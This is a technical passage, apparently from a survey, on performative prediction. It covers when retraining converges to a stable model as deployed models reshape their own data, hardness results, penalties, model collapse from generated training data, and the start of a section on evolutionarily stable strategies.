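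The 2020 proof of Perdomo and colleagues reached only part of this range. It required ε to be below γ/(β + γ) even for tiny steps, which is half the limit for full retraining when β = γ, and they asked whether the gap was real. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, showed that it was an artefact of the proof. Small steps converge for every ε below γ/β, provided that the stable model is not at the edge of the permitted set. Their step size is

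$$\eta = \frac{\gamma - \varepsilon\beta}{2(1+\varepsilon^2)\beta^2}$$

and each round multiplies the distance by at most 1 − η(γ − εβ)/2.

Small steps have a much weaker guarantee than full refits. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a full refit at least halves the distance to the stable point each round, while a small step is guaranteed to cut it by only 5%. The guarantee therefore allows up to 90 rounds, instead of 7, to reduce the distance to 1% of its starting value. At ε = 0.95, it allows about 14,000 rounds. Small steps can do better than this. For the coin, the formula gives a step size of 0.19 and a guaranteed cut of 15% a round, but the actual cut is 31%. Even so, small steps need more deployments than full refits, and for many operators deployments are the scarcer resource.

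### Learning from samples

So far we have assumed that the trainer knows the whole distribution D(θ). If she has only a sample from it, she can expect to get close to the stable model but not to reach it exactly.

In the version that Perdomo and colleagues prove for full retraining, the modeller wants to end within δ of the stable model, so she collects enough examples each round to keep the sampling error, measured in earth mover's distance, below εδ. While the model is farther away than δ, this error is smaller than the largest shift that the feedback can cause, so the two together are at most twice that shift. Retraining therefore still converges to within δ of the stable model if 2εβ/γ is below 1, which means the feedback can be only half as strong as it could be without sampling error. Once the model is within δ, the sampling error is too small to push it out again.

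The number of examples per round grows as 1/(εδ)ᵐ, where m is the number of features plus the outcome. For credit data with ten features and one outcome, halving δ multiplies the sample by 2¹¹, or 2,048. The sample grows this fast because the proof requires it to resemble the population in every respect, including many that don't affect the fit.

### Releasing after every update or after many

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid the exponential sample requirement by analysing single examples as they arrive. The trainer takes a gradient step on each example, and the steps get smaller over time. After each step, she decides whether to deploy the updated model, which shifts the data, or to keep learning from the current data.

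Their example is a self-defeating forecast of travel time. Suppose a trip usually takes 20 minutes, rain adds 6, and each minute the forecast rises above 20 deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. On a rainy day, a forecast of 24 minutes is stable because it matches the resulting travel time, 20 + 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 24. Under greedy deployment, the navigation company updates the forecast after each trip and publishes it immediately. Under lazy deployment, it updates its internal model after each trip but publishes only the last version after several days of traffic.

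Both schedules converge if the ratio r = εβ/γ is below 1 and the gradients of single examples are not too noisy. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k updates, which is the usual rate when the data do not respond to the model. The feedback makes the constant worse because γ − εβ replaces γ. To reach the same accuracy, the bound therefore requires 1/(1 − r)² times as many examples, which is 4 times as many at r = 0.5 and 400 times as many at r = 0.95.

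Under lazy deployment, the trainer collects about kᵅ examples in round k, where she chooses α. The model gets ever closer to the full refit on the current data, so the method approximates full retraining. For an expected squared distance of 1/10,000, and leaving out constants and a small correction to the exponents, the bounds scale as follows:

| Schedule | Deployments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
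| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1 million |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

Lazy deployment with a large α thus needs more examples but far fewer releases, which is worthwhile when data are plentiful and each release is expensive or forces people to adapt. The table leaves out constants, so it makes greedy deployment look better than it is under strong feedback. In simulations of forecasting an average that responds to the forecast, greedy deployment did better when ε was far below the threshold, but lazy deployment did better near the threshold, even with α = 1. Small values of α made faster progress early on, but larger ones did better in the long run.

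According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and Lin Xiao later proved that many other standard stochastic methods, including some that clip large gradients, converge to a stable model.

### A simulated bank

Perdomo and colleagues tried out the theorem on the credit records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. The data came from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Each record has ten features, and the simulated applicants could alter three of them: the share of their credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real-estate loans. After each deployment, applicants shift these features by −ε times the model's weights, as described earlier. Their default outcomes don't change, so the applicants look safer without being safer. The bank fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a quadratic penalty.

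The penalty makes γ about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the threshold γ/β is at most 0.027. Only one value of ε in the experiment, 0.01, was below the threshold. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. Small-step retraining followed the same pattern but converged more slowly. It converged for small ε even though none of the values was small enough for the paper's guarantee for small steps. The later proof covers ε = 0.01, but with a step more than 200 times smaller than the experiment's.

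Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the same simulator with one applicant at a time. Greedy deployment did better than lazy deployment at ε = 0.001. At ε = 100, about 10,000 times the threshold, lazy deployment did far better, and it improved further as α increased. They found the stable model by running full retraining until it converged, so full retraining evidently still worked there. The threshold covers the most damaging shift of a given size, but these applicants could change only three features and never their outcomes. Exceeding the threshold therefore doesn't imply that a system will diverge.

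### Neural networks

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by analyzing the loss as a function of the predictions instead. The squared error ½(f(x) − y)² is strongly convex in the prediction f(x), whatever network computes it. People also respond to predictions rather than parameters, so two networks that make the same predictions should produce the same data.

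They accordingly require that similar predictions lead to similar data. The distance between two models is now the average squared difference between their predictions. For the data they use the χ² divergence, which is the average squared relative difference between two probability densities. If ε_χ is the most that the divergence can be per unit of that distance, full retraining converges when

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_\chi}\; M}{\gamma} < 1$$

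Here M is the maximum slope of the loss and γ is its minimum curvature, both with respect to the prediction. C limits how much deployment can shrink any group's share of the population from its original level. For squared error with predictions between 0 and 1, M and γ are both 1.

This condition can be much stricter than the original one. Suppose that raising every applicant's score by 0.1 raises the default rate from 20% to 25%. The sensitivity under earth mover's distance is 0.5, and a bank that fits one score for everybody has a ratio of 0.5, so the original condition holds. The χ² divergence is 0.0156 and the squared difference between the predictions is 0.01, so ε_χ is at least 1.56 and the new condition fails. The divergence is also infinite if one model produces examples that are impossible under the other, so the new condition also fails for the simulated bank, where every applicant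 moves to a new point. Mofakhami and colleagues instead let rejected applicants draw new features from the original population, as someone might rewrite a social media post after a filter blocks it. They show that earth mover's distance cannot replace the χ² divergence in their theorem.

Retraining then converges to a single set of predictions, which many different parameters may produce. This requires that the average of any two permitted predictors is also permitted. A family of networks of a fixed size generally lacks this property, so retraining is only guaranteed to end up near a stable classifier. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network in every round, which nobody can check for a large network. In experiments on real data with simulated resampling, retraining did find stable classifiers.

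### Reusing older data

Khorsandi and colleagues remove the constant C by measuring differences between predictions on the population that the deployed model produces. They also show that mixing in older data extends the range in which retraining converges. If the trainer fits each model to an equal mix of the last two data sets, retraining converges for ratios √ε_χ·M/γ up to 1.155 when C is close to 1, and the stable models stay the same. They show that, under the original assumptions, no mix of past data can guarantee a rate faster than (εβ/2γ)ᵗ.

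Whether mixing helps depends on the direction of the feedback. If a forecast of θ leads to an outcome of 1 − 0.9θ, full retraining overshoots the stable point on alternate sides, and the distance to it is multiplied by 0.9 each round. With an equal mix of the last two data sets, the overshoots partly cancel and the factor falls to about 0.67. If the outcome is 1 + 0.9θ, the older data slow convergence, and the factor rises from 0.9 to 0.93.

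In a credit simulation where rejected applicants resample some features, retraining on two data sets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, especially in the early rounds. Adding more past data sets helped less and less, while computing time and memory grew in proportion to the number used.

### Prediction intervals at the stable model

A bank may want to know how far to trust each prediction. Conformal prediction replaces a single prediction with a set of possible outcomes. The trainer checks the model's errors on held-out data and makes the sets just large enough to contain the true outcome in, say, 90% of cases. This works if new cases resemble the held-out ones, but they may not once the model is deployed.

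*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies when conformal prediction sets can be valid on the stable model's data. It defines sensitivity, L, as the largest change in the probability of any event per unit of change in the model. Suppose the trainer stops at a distance d from the stable model and calibrates the sets to reach 90% coverage on fresh data from the current model. Moving to the stable model's data changes the probability of any event by at most Ld, so coverage there is at least 90% − Ld. With L = 0.5 and d = 0.02, coverage is at least 89%.

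If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both 90% coverage and informative prediction sets in every environment. The proof uses two environments with a single yes-or-no outcome. When the forecast is θ, the chance of "yes" is θ + 0.001 in one environment and θ − 0.001 in the other, with both values kept between 0.001 and 0.999. For any forecast, these chances differ by at most 0.002, so a modest sample is not enough to tell the environments apart. Yet the stable forecast is 0.999 in one and 0.001 in the other, so a set with 90% coverage in both has to include "yes" and "no". The same argument works for larger samples if the gap is made smaller.

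When L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9 as at L = 0. The data needed for greedy deployment grows in the same way as its own ratio approaches 1. In a simple lending model, L is the effect of receiving a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. If a loan changes the chance of default by 0.1 and the density never exceeds 3, L is at most 0.3. Crowding near the cut-off raises L, because a small change in the cut-off then alters many decisions.

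### When the bank sees only the loans it made

All these results assume that the trainer sees everyone's outcome, but a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted applicants can go badly wrong, even if the data do not respond to the model.

In their example, a feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest, and everybody repays. The model predicts repayment from a score θx, where θ is between 0 and some maximum B and a higher score means a higher predicted chance of repayment. The bank accepts applicants with scores of zero or more. On the full data the best θ is 0, because any larger value makes the predictions for the majority too low. But once the bank deploys a positive θ, it accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so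 retraining on their data gives θ = B, the permitted value farthest from the stable model at θ = 0.

They estimate a range for each rejected applicant's repayment probability and train against a smooth upper bound on the worst loss within that range. If similar people repay at similar rates, the ranges can be derived from accepted applicants. For example, if an accepted applicant has a 60% probability of repaying, and that probability changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance in the features, a rejected applicant one unit away has a probability between 45% and 75%.

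Valdrighi and colleagues bound how far this procedure can end up from the stable model, though they do not prove that it converges. Let κ be the largest difference in any round between the robust refit and the refit with all outcomes known. Each round adds an error of at most κ, and each later round shrinks that error by the ratio r, so the total is at most κ(1 + r + r² + …), or κ/(1 − r). In the long run, the model stays within 2κ of the stable one at a ratio of 0.5 and within 20κ at 0.95. κ is smaller when the bank rejects fewer people or has narrower brackets.

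In a lending simulation with credit scores based on data from the American credit-scoring company FICO, the robust procedure came closer to the stable model than any alternative. Reusing data from earlier deployments, as Khorsandi and colleagues propose, did almost no better than training on the latest accepted applicants. The main runs assumed that the bank knew how quickly repayment probability changes with the features. With a fixed cut-off, the bank cannot estimate this rate from accepted loans alone, because nobody below the cut-off gets a loan. Assuming a rate 50% too high increased the distance to the stable model from 0.212 to 0.282, while a rate 50% too low reduced it to 0.159. The lower rate gives narrower brackets, but these may not contain the true probabilities, in which case the guarantee fails.

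## What retraining does when the feedback is strong

Once the ratio εβ/γ reaches 1, the contraction proof no longer applies, and retraining can cycle or diverge. A small change to the travel-time example produces a cycle. Suppose a rainy trip takes 26 minutes when the forecast is 20, and each minute added to the forecast shortens the trip by a full minute instead of half a minute. A forecast of f then leads to a trip of 46 − f minutes. Under squared loss, each refit sets the forecast to the observed time, so forecasts that start at 24 alternate between 24 and 22 and never reach the stable forecast of 23.

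If each extra minute in the forecast shortens the trip by 1.2 minutes, the trip takes 50 − 1.2f minutes and the stable forecast is 22.7. Starting from 24, retraining gives 21.2, 24.6, 20.5 and 25.4, and the distance to the stable forecast grows by a fifth each round. If the company allows only forecasts from 15 to 30, the forecast ends up alternating between those two limits.

Smaller steps prevent this kind of overshoot. If the company moves a quarter of the way towards each refit, the forecasts are 23.3, 23.0 and 22.8, and they settle on 22.7. Smaller steps do not help when strong feedback is self-fulfilling. Suppose a video site predicts how much longer than average people will watch each video and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Without promotion, one video would get 0.1 minutes more than average. Promotion adds three minutes for each predicted minute, so a prediction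 of f leads to 0.1 + 3f. The stable prediction is −0.05, but a prediction of 0 leads to 0.1, then 0.4, then 1.3. Each refit moves the prediction farther from −0.05, and smaller steps only slow that movement.

If the model has a single parameter, the operator can still find the stable model by bisection. If she deploys a travel forecast of 22 minutes, the trip takes 23.6, so the forecast is too low. If she deploys 23, the trip takes 22.4, so the forecast is too high. Halving the interval between them ten times reduces it to about a thousandth of its original width. Bisection works however strong the feedback is, as long as the response is continuous. With many parameters, a model is no longer simply too high or too low, and the search can become much harder.

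### Why a better algorithm may not help

In January 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could find a stable model efficiently once the ratio exceeds 1. They settle for approximate stability. A model θ is stable up to a tolerance τ if, for every permitted φ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta)^{\top}(\varphi - \theta) \ge -\tau$$

The left side is the rate at which the loss on the current data changes as the trainer starts to move from θ towards φ, so the condition requires that no direction lowers the loss at a rate above τ. Finding such a model is PPAD-complete.

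PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument on directed graphs", is a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the problem that defines the class, arrows join a huge set of points, with at most one arrow into each point and one out of it, so the arrows form separate lines and loops. A short program computes the neighbours of any point. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end. One must exist because a finite line with one end has another. Following the arrows will reach it, but this can take about 10³⁰ steps if each point is labelled with 100 binary digits.

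PPAD contains every problem that can be translated efficiently into this one. A problem in the class is complete if all the others can be translated efficiently into it, so a fast algorithm for one complete problem would solve them all quickly. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is another complete problem. Despite decades of work, nobody has found a fast algorithm for it or proved that none exists.

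The proof for stable models disguises a hard problem as a retraining problem. Take the loss ½‖φ − z‖² and let the data be a single point, z = g(θ). Then β and γ are both 1, and the ratio equals the sensitivity of g. The best refit is g(θ), or the nearest permitted model. Now suppose F is a rule that assigns a direction to each model, and choose

$$g(\theta) = \theta - c\,F(\theta)$$

with a small positive c. The gradient of the loss at the deployed model is θ − g(θ), which is cF(θ). So a model is stable exactly when every move to another permitted model goes against −F, and many hard problems, including the search for Nash equilibria, ask for such a point.

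Two players who each show heads or tails make a simple case. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Let the model consist of their probabilities of showing heads, p and q, and let the data be the same two numbers, each nudged in the direction that its player would prefer:

$$g(p,q) = \big(p + 0.1(2q-1),\; q - 0.1(2p-1)\big)$$

The only stable model is p = q = ½, the Nash equilibrium of the game. The ratio is about 1.02. Retraining from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 circles the equilibrium about once every 32 rounds, and the model's distance from the equilibrium grows by 2% a round until it reaches the edge of the permitted square. Retraining with smaller steps of any fixed size also spirals outwards. This game is easy to solve by hand, but a model with a thousand parameters can encode a game with a thousand players, to which the hardness result applies.

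The size of the nudge, c, affects both the strength of the feedback and the tolerance at which finding a stable model is hard. If F changes by at most one unit per unit of θ, the ratio is at most 1 + c, and an error of τ in the retraining problem becomes an error of τ/c in the original one. The original problem is PPAD-hard at an error of about 0.0147, so finding a stable model is PPAD-hard with a tolerance of 0.001 for ratios up to 1.068, and with a tolerance of 0.0001 for ratios up to 1.007.

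This holds even when g is affine, meaning that the data are a fixed matrix times θ plus a constant. The difficulty comes from the limits on the parameters, each of which must lie between 0 and 1. Without these limits, a stable model would solve a system of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly. With them, each parameter in the solution can be at 0, at 1 or in between, so 20 parameters already give 3.5 billion combinations. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove hardness for other shapes of model space, such as a ball, but only when the tolerance is extremely small.

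Close to the threshold some algorithms still work where plain retraining fails. Halpern iteration averages each refit with the starting model, giving the starting model a weight of ½, then ⅓, then ¼. For the forecast that alternates between 24 and 22, it produces 23, 23.3, 23 and 23.2, and it closes in on 23. Leaving out constants, the known results are:

| Ratio εβ/γ | Finding a model that is stable up to τ |
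|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Halpern iteration needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/τ |
| Up to about 1 + τ⁴ | Time grows modestly with the number of parameters and of digits of accuracy |
| Up to about 1 + τ | Time grows as a power of 1/τ |
| Up to 1 + 68τ | PPAD-hard in the worst case |

The third row rests on a 2025 result by Jelena Diakonikolas. A separate bound by Anagnostides and colleagues, which does not depend on any assumption about PPAD, applies to algorithms that learn about the data only by deploying models and refitting. For some problems just above the threshold, the number of refits such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

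These worst cases were built to be hard. In the previous section's bank simulation, retraining still converged when the sensitivity was about 10,000 times the threshold. Strategic classification also has more structure than the hard instances. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that its stable models may be easier to find, but they leave the question open.

### Penalties and stable signals

The trainer can bring the ratio below the threshold of 1 by adding a quadratic penalty to the loss, which raises γ. Anagnostides and colleagues object that this can be destructive, "potentially eliminating the meaningful equilibria". In the coin game, a penalty of 0.05(p² + q²) lowers the ratio to 0.93 and retraining converges, but to p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, which is not an equilibrium of the game. A smaller penalty distorts the result less but converges more slowly. The ratio falls below 1 only once the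 coefficient reaches about 0.01, where the limit is p = 0.45 and q = 0.54.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, defends penalties. He assumes that the average outcome for an item with features x splits into a part that the model does not influence and a part that the model's own prediction adds:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x\,] = a\,f^*(x) + b\,f(x)$$

Here f is the deployed model, f* is what Hardt calls the stable signal, and a and b are the strengths of the two parts. For the video site, f* could be the quality of a video and b the effect of promotion. The trainer minimises the average of (φ(x) − y)² + δφ(x)². For each x the lowest point is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, so the next model is

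$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a\,f^* + b\,f_t}{1+\delta}$$

The deployed model may also change how often each kind of video appears. This does not affect the update, because the best prediction for one video does not depend on how common the others are. Each round multiplies the difference from the limit by b/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from every starting point exactly when |b| is below 1 + δ. The limit is af*/(1 + δ − b).

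With a = 0.1, b = 3 and δ = 6, the model's influence is thirty times as strong as the signal. The table shows the results for a good video (quality 1) and a mediocre one (quality 0.5), starting from a model that ranks the mediocre one higher.

| Round | Good, no penalty | Mediocre, no penalty | Good, δ = 6 | Mediocre, δ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.014 | 0.179 |
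| 2 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 11.45 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 34.4 | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 103.25 | 0.025 | 0.018 |

Without a penalty, the site's early mistake triples each round and the mediocre video stays ahead forever. With the penalty, the good video overtakes it in the fifth round. The model converges to 0.025f*, which ranks the videos by quality.

The unpenalised problem also has a stable model, af*/(1 − b), which here is −0.05f*. It predicts that the good video will do worse than average, so the site demotes it, and people then do watch it less than average. The same happens for every video, so the ranking is the exact reverse of quality, and the site is no worse off for losing this equilibrium.

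In the penalised limit, the good video gets 0.1 + 3 × 0.025 = 0.175 minutes more than average, seven times what the model predicts. This factor is always 1 + δ, so the trainer's choice of penalty determines the size of the predictions. Ranking videos requires only their order, but a bank that sets interest rates from predicted default rates needs the predictions themselves to be accurate.

Hardt replies that the trainer can work out the unpenalised stable model from two updates, without waiting for convergence. In the table the good video's prediction moves by 0.0143 and then by 0.0061, which is 3/7 as far. Each move is b/(1 + δ) times the one before, so b is 7 × 3/7 = 3. Undoing the update gives the stable part, af* = 7 × 0.0143 − 3 × 0 = 0.1, so the stable model is 0.1/(1 − 3) = −0.05. Here the trainer learns that the stable model is not worth deploying. If she deploys it anyway and keeps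 retraining without a penalty, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.243 in five rounds.

Whether a penalty preserves what we care about thus depends on the form of the feedback. In the video example, each prediction feeds back only on itself, with the same strength everywhere, so the penalty rescales the model and keeps the order the same. In the coin game, p and q act on each other, and the penalty moves the solution. Hardt extends the decoding to linear feedback between parameters, but the trainer then has to estimate a whole matrix. With ten parameters, this estimation takes at least eleven updates, and it requires that no parameter is at the edge of its permitted range.

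Retraining can also put items in the wrong order when the strength of feedback differs between them. Hardt allows b to depend on x, and the limit becomes af*(x)/(1 + δ − b(x)). Suppose promotion has a strength of 3 for the good video and 5 for another whose stable part is 0.08. With δ = 6 the limits are 0.025 and 0.04, so the worse video ranks higher. With δ = 50 the order is right again, but the predictions are tiny. Hardt writes that if a click is 90% display ranking and 10% item quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. This holds only if promotion helps all items about equally or the penalty is large enough to outweigh the differences.

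If only the order matters, the trainer can instead rescale the model to a fixed size after each refit. Hardt proves that for any positive b, however large, the rescaled model turns towards f*, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. Each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most b/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 3 that factor is 0.968, so a model that starts at a right angle to f* needs up to 75 rounds to come within 10 degrees. By comparison, the penalty of 6 more than halves the error each round.

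All these results require every kind of item to keep appearing in the data. A bank that never lends to some group violates this condition, however large the penalty, because it has no repayment data from that group to use in the refit.

### Models trained on their own output

Generative models enter the same loop when their text and images end up in the next training set. In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, and separately Sina Alemohammad and colleagues, showed that quality degrades when a model trains repeatedly on its own output, a failure researchers call model collapse. By the time Shumailov and colleagues published their results again in 2024, other groups were studying what prevents it.

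The simplest case is a bell curve. The trainer draws n numbers from the current curve, fits a new mean and spread to them, and repeats. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that the expected spread shrinks towards zero by at least a constant factor each round. This happens because the standard deviation of a small sample is on average slightly too low, and this error accumulates over the rounds. With 10 numbers per round, the factor is 0.973, and the curve keeps about 6% of its original spread after 100 rounds. With 1,000 numbers per round, it keeps about 97.5%.

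Hardt leaves sampling out. He assumes that the trainer fits the whole distribution of her data exactly, so a language model trained on a mixture reproduces that mixture. Let P* be the distribution of the next word in real text, Pₜ the model's distribution in round t, and λ the generated share of the training data. Then

$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*)$$

With 90% generated text, the distance to real text shrinks by 10% a round and reaches 1% of its initial value after 44 rounds. Real text is the stable signal here, and any constant share of it, however small, is enough for the distance to shrink to zero. The share may even fall over time, for instance as 1/t, as long as the shares add up to infinity. With no real text, the model doesn't change. Collapse therefore comes from sampling and fitting errors, which this analysis leaves out.

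Bertrand and colleagues include these errors and get a stricter condition. They keep a fixed set of real examples and add r generated examples for each real one in every round. If the family of models can reproduce the real data exactly, retraining is stable for r below ½, which means that more than two thirds of the data are real. Their contraction factor is r/(1 − r), which reaches 1 at r = ½, whereas Hardt's formula gives r/(1 + r), which is below 1 for every r. A family that fits less well needs a larger share of real data. The guarantee covers only models that start near the best one, and the condition is sufficient but perhaps not necessary.

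Their experiments fall between the two. They repeatedly fine-tuned image generators on 50,000 small photographs of objects or 70,000 of faces, together with generated images. Generators trained only on their own output deteriorated every time. One diffusion model, the type behind most image generators of the time, stayed stable on the object photographs even at r = 1. On the faces, the same type of model was stable only for r below ½.

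Developers usually keep old data. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the loop stays stable when each round's output joins a growing pool that still contains the original real data. Hardt's version shows that keeping old data also slows convergence. Suppose every round adds 10 units of real text and 90 of generated text. If the pool keeps everything, the distance to real text after t rounds falls only as t^−0.1, so halving it takes a thousandfold increase in the number of rounds. If each round instead uses only new data in the same proportions, halving takes seven rounds. Old generated text dilutes each new batch of real text, though it also limits the damage from a single bad round.

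None of this applies unchanged when people choose which outputs go back into the training set, because their choices also push the model in a particular direction.

### Stability for a mixture of models

The hardness result concerns a single stable model. The task is easier for a learner who may switch between several models at random. The country road that jams whenever the forecast chance of a jam is below one half has no stable forecast. If the forecaster refits on all past evenings instead of only the last one, her forecast is the share of past evenings with a jam. Starting from 0, she forecasts 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, ³⁄₇ and so on. Her forecasts approach one half, and the road soon jams every other evening.

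Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that this is an instance of a general rule. They call a mixture of models stable if its average loss, with each model scored on the data it produces, is no higher than the loss of any single model on all of those data pooled. In the traffic example, the pooled data contain jams on half the evenings, so no fixed forecast can have a loss below 0.25, and the learner's loss approaches 0.25. The 0, 1, 0, 1 cycle of full retraining is not stable, because its loss is 1 every evening, while a constant forecast of one half would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same outcomes.

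The argument uses regret, the learner's total loss over T rounds minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Many online learning algorithms guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T, even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data. The guarantee therefore covers a population that reacts to the model, which is a milder case. If the learner runs one of these algorithms and then draws at random from the T models it produced, the mixture is stable up to a tolerance of regret/T. When the loss is strongly convex, one such algorithm is to refit each round on one new example together with all earlier ones. If the slope of the loss is at most 1 and γ is 1, its tolerance after 100 rounds is 0.028. Online gradient descent needs only a convex loss, and with all constants equal to 1 its tolerance after 100 rounds is 0.15.

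The result puts no condition on the distribution map, which matters for decisions with a cut-off. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that threshold. If many pupils share a score, a tiny change in the model can move all of them across the threshold at once, so the map is not ε-sensitive for any finite ε.

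A mixture is stable in a weaker sense, since it need not contain any model that is best for its own data. The learner must also keep drawing models at random, so a bank using such a mixture would sometimes treat identical applicants differently.

Building the mixture can also take many deployments, with the number growing at least in proportion to 1/τ for a tolerance of τ. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces this to roughly d·log(1/τ), where d is the number of parameters. After each deployment, the learner estimates the average gradient of the loss on the new data. If the loss is convex, no model on the uphill side has a lower loss on those data than the deployed one, so the learner discards that side and deploys a model near the middle of what remains. Once almost nothing remains, the learner computes the weights of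 the mixture from the data already collected.

With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, d·log(1/τ) is about 69 deployments. The online route takes on the order of 1,000 for a strongly convex loss and a million for a merely convex one. These figures omit constants and some logarithms. The difference would matter to a platform that gathers hundreds of thousands of examples a day but can release only a few dozen models a year. In the worst case, no method can do much better than d·log(1/τ) when τ is below 1/d.

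The same paper shows that if εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the parameters in the mixture is a stable model, up to the same tolerance. The number of deployments needed does not depend on how close the ratio is to 1, whereas ordinary retraining slows without limit as the ratio approaches 1. When the ratio is above 1, the average need not be stable, which is consistent with the hardness result.

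A stable mixture is guaranteed only if the loss is convex. Suppose forecasts lie between 0 and 1, the outcome z equals the deployed model's forecast, and a candidate forecast φ has loss 1 − (z − φ)², which falls as φ moves away from z. Every deployed model then has a loss of 1 on the data it produces, while a constant forecast of either 0 or 1 has a loss of at most 0.75 on the pooled data. No mixture is stable, because one of these two forecasts always beats it by at least 0.25. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so it has no guarantee of a stable mixture either.

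### Outside drift, memory and other learners

So far the data change only because the model does. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a share w of the data come from a source that ignores the model and may drift on its own:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-w)\,D(\theta) + w\,P_t$$

Outside data weaken the feedback. If they make up a share w of the data, retraining converges to the current stable model whenever (1 − w)εβ/γ is below 1. When half the data come from outside, retraining therefore converges if εβ/γ is below 2. In the travel example, if half the drivers never look at a forecast, the coefficient changes from −1.2 to −0.6, and the oscillation dies out instead of growing.

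But the stable model now moves whenever the outside source does, and retraining lags behind it. If the stable model moves by 0.1 minutes a round and each refit leaves 60% of the gap, the forecast stays within 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25 minutes of it in the long run. Lee and Zrnic similarly bound the learner's total excess loss over the moving stable models by a constant times the sum of the initial gap and the total distance those models move. This bound can become very loose when the outside source jumps unpredictably.

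They tested this on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, with simulated applicants who adjust the features they can change. When the outside population shifted at random every round, retraining did better the faster that population's share shrank. When the outside population stayed fixed, a larger share gave a smaller excess loss. Like Hardt's stable signal, outside data help retraining settle only if they stay fixed.

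In 2022 Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj extended the basic theory to include memory, meaning that the data depend on past deployments as well as the current one. Memory can help or hinder convergence. Suppose drivers adjust slowly, so that each round's travel time is halfway between the last one and the one the new forecast would eventually cause. With a coefficient of −1.2, retraining now multiplies the distance to the stable forecast by −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, so a loop that would diverge without memory converges quickly. With a self-fulfilling coefficient of 0.5, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and retraining converges more slowly.

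Several learners can also retrain on the same world. Suppose two navigation companies each shorten the trip by 0.6 minutes for every minute in their forecasts. If one retrains while the other keeps its forecast fixed, the retraining settles. If both refit to the same trips at once, their effects add up to 1.2 and both forecasts swing more and more widely, though each company would measure its own feedback as weak. Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu proved in 2023 that learners who predict the same outcome can converge if they adjust cautiously, and that their forecasts can become chaotic if they adjust too fast. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to both settings. If every learner runs a no-regret algorithm, the joint mixture of their models is stable for each of them, but this again describes the pooled record, and the individual forecasts can still swing.

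## Evolutionarily stable strategies and what is best for the population

Evolutionary biologists had a theory of a similar loop decades before performative prediction. Animals are part of one another's environment, so a new behaviour that spreads through a population changes the conditions in which it first did well. A behaviour can persist even though the animals would be better off if they all did something else.

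The theory grew out of the question of why animals hold back in fights. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer stop attacking when a rival turns away and exposes its side. Biologists used to explain this restraint as good for the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) objected that this explanation assumes selection between groups, which works only in rather special circumstances. Within a group, a deer that won more mates by attacking an exposed rival would leave more offspring, whatever the effect on the species. They asked instead whether restraint could benefit the individual.

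They simulated contests between five types of fighter, with a payoff of 60 for winning, −100 for a serious injury and small amounts for scratches and time saved. A Hawk always fights dangerously, while a Mouse never does and runs from any opponent that does. A Retaliator fights by the conventions unless its opponent breaks them. Among Hawks, a Hawk earned −19.5 on average and a rare Mouse earned 19.5, so a population of Hawks would not last. Among Retaliators, no type earned more than the Retaliators' 29.0. Each comparison holds the opponents fixed, as a trainer holds the data fixed when she compares candidate models.

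### How biologists score a mutant

Biologists call the prevailing type the resident and a rare newcomer the mutant. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) defines fitness as the average rate at which a type would multiply in a given environment. The environment is everything that affects the individuals, including the number and behaviour of their own kind. A mutant is at first too rare to change the environment that the residents have created, and its growth rate there is called its invasion fitness.

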